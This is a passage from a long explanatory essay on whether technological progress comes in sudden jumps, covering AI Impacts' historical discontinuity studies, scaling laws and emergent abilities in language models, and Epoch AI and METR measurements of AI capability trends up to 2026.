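| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Warmest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

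Some famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin did not push American syphilis deaths below their trend, and those deaths were already falling fast before doctors could have been using it widely. With the printing press, book production doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, but the researchers found no robust jump. Neither of the two AI trends they studied, chess ratings and image recognition, jumped even ten years ahead. AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 success at labelling images set off the boom in deep learning, was a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend was based on two years of competition results.

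Jumps were much more common in features of a product than in measures of how well it does its main job. AI Impacts classed 16 of the trends as features, such as the size of a ship, which people value but which are not the point of the product. Eleven of those 16 had a jump of more than a century, counting the doubtful ones. None of the six trends that roughly measured how well a product does its main job had a jump that large. The samples are small, but the pattern fits Christiano's argument that competition removes large, easy improvements. A shipping company competes to carry cargo cheaply and has little reason to build the largest ship in the world.

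Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The highest known superconducting temperature rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before 1987 and by about 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The pyramids are a reason for caution, because Egyptian builders went from 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres in about a hundred years, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

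### Explosives and ships

Chemists rate an explosive by the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale. The atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 reached about 4,500. The rise from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, so the old pace was one doubling every 500 years. The rest of the sum is:

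doublings needed = log₂(4,500 ÷ 2) ≈ 11.1

years at the old pace = 11.1 × 500 ≈ 5,600

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that nuclear weapons jumped about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. In the data behind that figure, explosive strength rose from 0.5 for gunpowder in about the year 800 to 1.85 in 1942 for hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before the bomb. That is 1.89 doublings in 1,142 years, or one every 605 years. At that rate, the remaining 11.2 doublings to the bomb would have taken about 6,800 years, which differs from the paper's figure because of rounding. A straight line through the same two points would give 3.8 million years. The jump is large on any sensible curve, but the estimate depends too much on the choice of curve to be a precise measurement.

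Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if explosives had improved gradually over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. She thinks this jump happened because no natural energy source lies between chemical and nuclear energy, and she sees no obvious counterpart in AI.

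Nuclear weapons may not have jumped ahead of the trend in cost per unit of explosive power. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT price covers only the explosive, while the nuclear figure covers the whole bomb. Still, the cost of a given amount of destruction in 1945 was much less surprising than the amount a single aircraft could destroy.

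Whether the SS Great Eastern was much of a jump depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, jumped ahead of the trend just as shipbuilders were moving from wood to metal, according to Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*. AI Impacts had no full record of the world's largest ships, so it estimated the trend from the Royal Navy's largest warships, which had recently been about as big as any other ships. If their size was growing by a steady percentage, the Great Eastern came about 400 years early.

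But the percentage had been rising. The warships fit a hyperbola better, which is a curve of this form:

size = constant ÷ (end year − current year)

On a hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the size becomes infinite in a particular year, which for these ships was in the late 1860s. Measured against this curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend. Even an infinitely large ship would have been little further ahead, because the curve had only about that many years left before it reached infinity. *Historic trends in ship size* (AI Impacts, 2019) found that the eleven smaller jumps in warship tonnage also disappear when measured this way.

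A careful observer in 1858 would have had good reason to prefer the hyperbola, since it fit the past better. But it failed completely as a forecast because, by many measures, nobody built a larger ship than the Great Eastern for about forty years. As far as Grace can tell, Brunel built the ship because he thought it was a good idea. It never filled its holds, and it lost money until its owners sold it to lay telegraph cable.

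### Aircraft and missiles

Until 1919, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic. Their record average speed rose from about 11 knots in 1841 to about 26 knots in 1909, or roughly 0.22 knots a year. John Alcock and Arthur Brown then flew across at an average of 106 knots. At the earlier rate, ships would have taken about 361 years to gain those 80 knots. Ten years had passed since the last record, so the flight was about 351 years ahead of the trend.

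Aircraft became faster gradually, but under the rule AI Impacts used, their speed counted towards the transatlantic record only once they could carry a living person across the ocean. That required a range of about 1,600 miles, and the first aeroplanes, from 1903, flew only hundreds of feet. The Wright brothers' machine had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the best liners averaged by 1909. Even with enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, and that estimate is generous because it compares a momentary top speed with an average over a whole voyage. In the sixteen years after 1903, aircraft speeds rose much more quickly than ship speeds, and all of that gain appeared in the record at once when aircraft became able to make the crossing.

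This is a threshold effect in which the threshold is on a different measure from the one people are watching. AI Impacts found no jump in the airspeed record in 1919, and only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress between 1903 and 1976. The Atlantic crossing can't have surprised aviators much either, because the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for it, suspended during the war, and several teams were preparing to try.

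Grace thinks someone could plausibly have predicted the next jump in the same way. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which travelled at about 10,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record of weapons delivery, from 1945, flew at 288 knots. The shortest time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

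A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the angle that carries it farthest has this average speed over the ground:

ground speed = √(g × distance ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, the answer is about 6,900 knots, close to the 7,000 that Grace gives. A missile that could cross the ocean at all therefore had to be more than twenty times as fast as the 1945 aircraft. Rockets were gaining speed more quickly than aircraft were. An observer who knew both trends and the formula could have said that the record would one day leap by hundreds of years, and could have estimated when by extending the rocket trend to the required speed.

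The observer would still have needed to know to watch rockets. That is much easier to see now than it would have been in 1940, and Grace worked it out more than sixty years after 1957.

Other jumps on the list came with very different amounts of warning. The telegraph cable came with plenty, since its backers made five public attempts in nine years. The superconductor of 1987 surprised experts. Physicists understood a Nobel Prize-winning theory to rule out superconductors at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, and the new material worked at over 90. They had a year's notice at most, from the surprising discovery the year before of a material with a threshold near 30. Nuclear weapons fall somewhere between the two. Nobody could have extrapolated them from earlier explosives, but physicists who knew about fission had several years to see what it might do.

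### Whether the sample is fair

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one robust jump of more than a century of progress. AI Impacts acknowledges that this is a poor estimate for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps, and treats the figure as a loose upper bound. However, the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history, so they may have missed jumps outside those periods.

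In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps when they compiled it. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity in their progress, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 percent of the list. These include aviation, radar, printing, transistors and nuclear weapons.

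Sempere's standard was looser than AI Impacts', and he guessed that only about a third of his 12 technologies would pass its tests. That would leave 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounds to 10. A researcher from AI Impacts replied in the comments that Sempere had estimated how many technologies look like strong candidates for a jump, while the 32 percent is the share of strong candidates that turn out to have a large and robust one. Both studies had covered eight of his technologies. He had rated seven of them as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. Applying three in seven to his 12 gives about 5 technologies in 50, or 10 percent. This is fairly close to his own estimate, although three confirmed cases are a very small sample.

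Sempere also found that the first big jump came after an average of 88 years, with a range of 13 to 163. He counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology, whichever was later, and left out printing. His figures suggest roughly a 1 percent chance per year for a technology that will jump at some point, or 0.1 percent per year for a technology about which you know nothing else. AI Impacts also found an average of 0.1 percent per year in its trends. The match is probably a coincidence, because AI Impacts studied trends that people had picked out as jumpy and Sempere did not.

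Sempere's method depends heavily on his own judgement. He admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them, and suggests pooling the judgements of several people. But his survey weakens the objection that jumps appear only because researchers looked for them, because he found a fair number in a list that somebody else had drawn up for another purpose.

The choice of metrics is a harder problem, and the survey doesn't solve it. AI Impacts chose what to measure after it knew which technologies had mattered, whereas an explosives expert in 1940 would have had to choose a metric before knowing about the bomb. Nuclear weapons show a jump in explosive power per kilogram but no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. With enough metrics to choose from, a historian can make almost any invention look sudden or gradual. AI Impacts limited this problem by looking for natural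 measures and by publishing the smooth trends along with the jumpy ones.

### Continuous to whom?

The first comment under Sempere's survey uses Yudkowsky's point about hindsight to criticize the survey's approach. With enough archives and hindsight, the commenter argues, people can show that nearly anything was continuous, including the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus pandemic. A few specialists may have watched a number rise for years without knowing what it would lead to, and a curve that someone else draws much later doesn't help the people whom the event surprised. The commenter suggests asking whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and their decisions. For example, the Aztecs saw none of the earlier European ships, so the arrival of large ones was sudden for them even though progress may look smooth on a graph of European shipbuilding.

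Sempere replied that he had not smoothed over jumps in this way. He counted radar as discontinuous because progress was so fast, even though it went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last. It was certainly sudden for German submarine crews, whose boats became much less effective once the Allies deployed it. He added that if he had wrongly judged some jumps to be smooth, his count of 12 big jumps would be too low.

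Progress that looks smooth on a graph can still surprise the people it affects, and AI Impacts measured only the smoothness. To learn whether people were surprised, a historian would have to find out who had the figures at the time and whether they understood them. Before the transatlantic flight, the public could follow progress in aircraft through the newspapers. Few people could follow progress toward the atomic bomb, because the Manhattan Project was secret. AI in 2026 is partly like each, since anyone can try the released models but METR's evidence about Anthropic's pace remains mostly private.

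### Using the rate for AGI

The historical rate of large jumps is useful mainly as evidence against extreme views. Bridges, guns, ships and superconductors have all had large jumps, so nobody can rule one out for AI by claiming that technology never jumps. But most technologies seem never to have had one, so a person who expects a jump in AI needs a reason specific to AI. Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large jump in AI from about 10 percent to about 30 percent, with perhaps a 2 percent chance per year if a jump is coming, though he says he did not do this in a principled way. He also warns that such estimates may hold only while humans do the research.

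Large robust jumps occurred in only 0.1 percent of years per trend, but they contributed an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress because each was so large. If AGI is a particular level on some scale, the 14 percent figure is more relevant. For example, explosives passed nearly every level between 2 and 4,500 in a single jump, so someone in 1900 who wondered how they would reach 1,000 should have expected it to happen suddenly, even though jumps are rare in any given year. The 14 percent comes from trends that people had suggested because of their jumps, so the figure for ordinary trends is probably lower.

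The greatest difficulty is that AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and AI progresses very fast. A commenter on Sempere's survey imagined that a government had secretly run a Manhattan Project for AI. It might have cost $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much as the largest projects of the time, which cost about $100 million. But the computing power used for the largest AI systems had been growing more than tenfold a year, so a ten-thousandfold leap would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts would not have counted it, because its threshold is ten years.

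On a trend that grows tenfold a year, a ten-year jump is a factor of ten billion, and a hundred-year jump is a one followed by a hundred zeros. Such a trend seems unlikely ever to produce a large discontinuity by this definition. The Washington Monument, by contrast, counted as a jump of a century with only 9 metres of extra height. Even if AI has had no discontinuities in this sense, it could still have made leaps that would shock people living through them, and any estimate for AI that uses the historical rate has to adjust for how steep AI's trends already are.

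The rate of progress also can't show which level will matter, as Alexander's imaginary AI illustrated. Extending a steady line for another year or two often works, according to *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but that predicts only how high the line will be. The transatlantic cases are encouraging because the important level was a distance that could be measured on a map. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Other commenters on Sempere's survey disagreed about GPT-3 for a similar reason. One thought it had just continued the trend in how well language models predict text. Another agreed that it was probably no great jump, but said a model can stay on that trend and still leap ahead in reasoning or writing code, and that a leap in any one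 important ability would be enough.

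## Scaling experiments on smooth training and sudden abilities

The commenters who disagreed about GPT-3 had two measurements in mind: how well a model predicts text and what it can do. Scaling experiments compare the two. Researchers train a series of models in the same way, each with more computing power than the last, and check whether they could have predicted the large models' results from the small ones.

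### Why training loss is predictable

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, the model gives every possibility a probability. Its error, or loss, depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss on one token = −ln(probability given to the right token)

If the model gives the right token a 50 percent chance, the loss on that token is 0.69. At 90 percent, it is 0.11. Training loss is the average of these losses over a very large amount of text.

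As training compute grows, this average falls along a curve that researchers call a scaling law. The version in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is:

average loss = a × C^b + c

Here C is training compute and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that remains no matter how much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the first term. A developer who has seen this in a few small models can calculate that ten thousand times as much compute will remove about 59 percent of that term. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites loss curves that cover more than seven orders of magnitude, a range of over ten million to one.

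Researchers found this pattern by measurement and have no agreed theory of why it holds. Averaging is probably part of the reason. Michaud and colleagues hypothesized in 2023 that predicting text requires many small, separate skills and that larger networks have room to learn more of them. A network could then learn each skill abruptly while its average error over all text hardly changed.

If so, the average also doesn't show which skills a model has. Worked sums make up a tiny share of ordinary text, so a model could go from very bad to excellent at arithmetic with almost no change in its loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues showing that two models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on particular tasks. Ganguli and colleagues had already contrasted "predictability" with "surprise" in 2022. *Quantifying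 construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that they meant researchers can expect general improvement from scale, while specific abilities surprise even the systems' designers.

### The catalogue of sudden abilities

Wei and his co-authors, most of them at Google, collected examples of such surprises. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". As training compute increases, the score on an emergent ability stays near random guessing and then rises sharply.

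One example was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² calculations. Google's LaMDA models improved at about 10²³. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² calculations or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest models scored much higher. Wei also kept an online list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, and asked readers to email him any he had missed.

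The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be responsible, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's later model PaLM had the same general design as GPT-3 but used about eight times as much compute, and it did better than chance. GPT-3's developers knew their model very well, but when scores did not improve with scale, they suspected a flaw in the design, although more scale was enough.

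### Ten tokens that must all be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then:

chance of a right answer = (chance that each token is right)¹⁰

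| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Counting wrong tokens shows steady improvement as models scale, while counting only fully correct answers shows almost none for a long time and then a jump. Small tests make the jump look more sudden because they can miss low success rates. If answers are ten tokens long, a model that gets each token right half the time solves about one problem in a thousand, so it will probably score zero on a test of a hundred problems and seem to lack the ability altogether.

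Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The sharp jumps disappeared when they counted the edits needed to correct each answer. When they kept the strict rule but used many more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also examined the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92 percent of the claims relied on one of two scoring rules: exact match with the right answer, or full marks if the model's most probable choice is correct. Finally, they made image-recognition models appear to have emergent abilities by scoring them just as strictly.

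Wei's team had partly anticipated this. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability models assigned to the right answer was already improving in small models whose scores were flat. But they noted that this did not let anyone predict when the scores would rise sharply.

### When almost right is no use

The strict rule is the right one for many purposes. A payment to an account number with one wrong digit doesn't reach the person it was meant for. If a model goes from 90 to 99 percent accuracy per token, someone who needs ten correct tokens goes from succeeding about one time in three to about nine times in ten. This threshold effect is just as real to the user when the underlying accuracy improves smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability that jumps on one metric and climbs smoothly on another should count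 as emergent.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept much of this. They wrote that large models may still have emergent abilities, that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no study on whether human judgement has thresholds. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described their work under a heading that made a stronger claim, "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

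Their formula can predict some jumps. A researcher who measures accuracy per token in small models, and knows how many tokens must be right, can calculate when the success rate will rise sharply, much as one could work out from the growing range of aircraft when they would cross the Atlantic. But the researcher has to know the task in advance and have the right answers to it. Nobody knows how many steps a model must get right to carry out a scientific project, or how many of its mistakes it would correct along the way.

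Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at intermediate stages of training on MMLU and on C-Eval, another set of exam questions. They used ordinary accuracy and two continuous measures based on the probabilities the model gave to the answers. All three measures began to improve markedly only when the training loss fell below a certain level. Loss is predictable, but to predict when an ability will appear, researchers also need to know the critical level for each task, which they normally find by training a model past it.

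Schaeffer and other colleagues described an additional problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The score depends on the probability that a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer a 30 percent probability chooses correctly if three wrong answers have about 23 percent each, but wrongly if one of them has 40 percent. A forecaster therefore has to predict how probability will be divided among the wrong answers, which is harder than predicting that the right one will become more likely.

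Lu and colleagues doubt that the abilities are new. In a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they attribute these abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are and can't yet tell whether newer methods will make them easier to forecast.

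### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

Most of this argument concerns curves drawn after the models existed, but OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of computer code shortly after the training run began, without using any results from the run. It fitted the scaling law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

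OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how difficult smaller models had found them. For each group it extended this relationship:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The published graph covers the third-easiest group of problems, for which the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

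This was an impressive result over a very large range, but OpenAI chose favourable conditions. The logarithm of the pass rate reflects small improvements that a count of problems solved can miss. The method also needs a pass rate for each smaller model, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. This excluded the problems most likely to produce a surprise, which are those that small models never solve.

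The same report includes a trend that reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and judges whether it was a good decision. The answer should depend on the odds, but the model has seen examples in which good bets also happened to win, and in the test case the outcome doesn't match the odds. Larger models had been getting worse at this, but GPT-4 did much better, so extending the earlier trend would have given a prediction in the wrong direction. OpenAI said that some capabilities remained hard to predict and that it planned to register more predictions before future training runs.

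### How often task scores follow a curve

Later researchers have tested whether GPT-4's coding result was typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks on which another group had tested a series of models. After a simple transformation of the loss, scores rose in a straight line on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

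Small differences in procedure could change the results. On Commonsense QA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores went up and down while another group's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task. Lourie and his co-authors studied how well existing results fit a line and did not make new forecasts, but a forecaster would have to know beforehand which tasks belong to the 39 percent.

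Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. At Apple, they ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and predicted scores on twelve popular tests directly from compute, without going through the loss. Their formula is similar to OpenAI's:

−ln(score) = A ÷ C^α

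If multiplying compute by a certain factor halves the negative logarithm of a model's score, four such increases raise the score from 2 percent to 14, 38, 61 and then 78 percent. The score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so an apparent breakthrough can fit a smooth curve. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first subtracted the score that a model would get by guessing.

They fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over the twelve tests was 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The error on LBPP, a coding test, was only 1.5 points, but this was 13 percent of the score because models scored poorly. In one comparison, predicting the loss first and then converting it to a score gave errors of more than 4 points, against 1.5 for the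 direct formula. The two-step method sometimes fitted the smaller runs better but still gave worse predictions, because errors in the first step grew in the second.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Lourie's team counted a sudden S-shaped rise as a failure of the straight-line law, but Apple's formula can fit such a rise. The Apple researchers also left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance, because those results were too noisy, and they found that predictions became reliable only above a threshold of compute that differed between tasks. Their method therefore works best once a model has begun to show an ability, and it gives little help in predicting whether an ability that no model has yet shown will appear.

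*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes another approach, a neural network trained to predict a model's later scores from its scores earlier in training and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for standard S-shaped curves, and it also worked on families of models it wasn't trained on. It doesn't require scores to rise, which helps because scores on some of the tasks level off or get worse with scale.

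### Forecasting the jump itself

All these methods extrapolate from scores. Researchers could instead look inside a model for the parts that an ability requires, and treat their appearance as a warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a preprint, tests this on a simple ability called induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, the model predicts B the next time A appears. To do this, it first needs a component that tracks which token came before each one.

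The experiment used 30 small language models that had identical settings but learned induction at different times because of chance differences in training. The time at which the component formed predicted the order in which they learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 out of a possible 1. The warning typically came 975 training steps before a model learned induction, or about 15 percent of the whole run. The experiment then tested the rule, without any adjustment, on two kinds of model that had not been used to develop it. The true time fell within the predicted range in 10 of 10 runs for one kind and 9 of 10 for the other.

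The experiment also included an artificial language in which the component was useful for something else, and models that could not learn induction. All ten of those models formed the component anyway, so a warning based on it alone gave a false alarm every time. A stricter rule that looked for a combination of parts gave no false alarms. Of these studies, this one comes closest to forecasting a sudden ability, but the method requires someone to name the ability and know its parts. Nobody can yet do that for something as complicated as planning a cyberattack, and the result covers only small models.

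### Reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have also put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning. After a model has learned to predict text, it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time to find out whether the results follow a curve. They used:

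score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. The model has made half the possible gain when compute C reaches C_mid, and B controls how steeply the score rises. The largest test, on a model with 8 billion parameters, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours and extended it to 100,000. The actual scores followed the extended curve closely. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

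Different training recipes had different ceilings, and some that looked better early on fell behind later. The researchers also predicted scores on mathematics problems of the same kind as those used in training. In some runs with small batches of problems, these scores kept rising while scores on outside tests stopped improving, so an accurate forecast of the former would have been misleading about performance on outside tests.

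*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that extrapolation to twice the compute was again reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for coding and planning, where training was noisier. Both types of curve fitted the existing data almost perfectly, so a close fit did not guarantee a good forecast. The ceiling usually becomes visible only late in training, beyond what most teams can afford, and a team that stops earlier can't be sure how much improvement remains.

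A factor of two is also a small increase in compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on its reasoning model o3 as on its predecessor, o1, so a forecast tested only over a doubling would not have covered that increase.

### More computing, prompts and tools after training

People can also get more from a finished model by using more computing power each time they run it. The simplest way is to let it try a problem several times and count a success if any attempt works. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula for this on HumanEval, using smaller models and up to 32 attempts. Its predictions for larger models and more attempts were off by an average of 2.8 points. Extra attempts helped better-trained models more, so a test with one attempt can understate the difference between two models. However, repeated attempts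 are useful only if something can recognise the right one, and the gains from longer reasoning in a single attempt may follow a different curve.

Performance also depends on the amount of material in the prompt. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) combines this amount with training compute in a single formula, which accurately predicted the performance of two versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

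A new way of using a model is much harder to anticipate before anyone has invented it. Researchers found in 2022 that asking a model to write out its intermediate steps could greatly improve its answers to mathematics problems. Among the LaMDA models that Wei and colleagues describe, this beat ordinary prompting only in those trained with at least about 10²³ calculations, so tests on smaller models would have suggested that the technique was useless. They also list two step-by-step prompting methods published in 2022 that worked on the largest GPT-3 model, which dates from 2020. Such a discovery raises a model's score without any more training compute.

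The model size needed for arithmetic can depend heavily on the method. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- or five-digit numbers. Training LaMDA models to write down their working began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, more than four thousand times fewer. The models and tests differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but 175 billion parameters is not a general minimum for addition. Tools can have a similar effect, since a model that makes mistakes in long sums can avoid most of them with a calculator.

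### What stays fixed in these experiments

Scaling experiments predict well partly because researchers hold so much constant. Krajewski's team used one architecture and one training procedure, and warned that the rates of improvement may depend on them. When they trained similar models only on web text, the curves for general knowledge still held, but performance in mathematics and coding fell to chance. Khatri's team changed the numerical precision of a model's final layer and raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Even a careful fit to the earlier results could not have predicted that improvement, because those results came from the old procedure.

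Larger changes of method raise the same problem. A curve for text prediction that was fitted before developers had reasoning models has no term for reinforcement learning. Trends that combine many developers' models reflect such changes, but only after somebody has made them. The curves also predict only test scores. OpenAI could predict how often GPT-4 would pass a set of short Python problems, but that prediction didn't estimate how many programmers would use the model or how much more software they would produce.

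## Measured capability trends and the acceleration of 2024

Scaling experiments compare models that one team trained in one way. To measure how fast AI as a whole is improving, researchers have to compare models that rival companies trained by different and partly secret methods. Most tests don't stay useful long enough for this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that models typically reach the top of a new benchmark within months or years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon are meant to cover a longer period. On both measures, progress sped up in 2024, although analysts established this only afterwards and the reason is still unclear.

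### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A bad model and a terrible one may both score 0 percent on a hard test, and a good model and an excellent one may both score 100 percent on an easy one. Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore join about 40 tests of different difficulty into one scale. They assume that each model has a single capability C. Each test has a difficulty D and a slope s, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. In its simplest form, the expected score is an S-curve:

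score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. Models with capabilities of 120, 130, 140, 150 and 160 would score 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. A computer works backwards from the real scores of about 200 models to find the best-fitting capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

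Epoch AI uses this method to maintain the ECI. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch says absolute values are meaningless by themselves. Older scores can shift slightly when new results come in, because Epoch refits all the scores together. Epoch acknowledges that developers can train for particular tests, in which case the index will overrate their models.

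### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits an S-curve to the results. For a task that takes a person t hours, the curve has this form:

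chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The number k determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another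 third and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new values were within the old margins of error. METR calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year at the 196-day pace and about 17-fold at the 89-day pace. In March, METR corrected a calculation error, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, so the latest pace was probably a little slower than a doubling every 89 days.

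### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 models that set a record when they came out and fitted two straight lines to their scores, joined at a single date. Of the 5,000 dates it tried, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The best score rose by about 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

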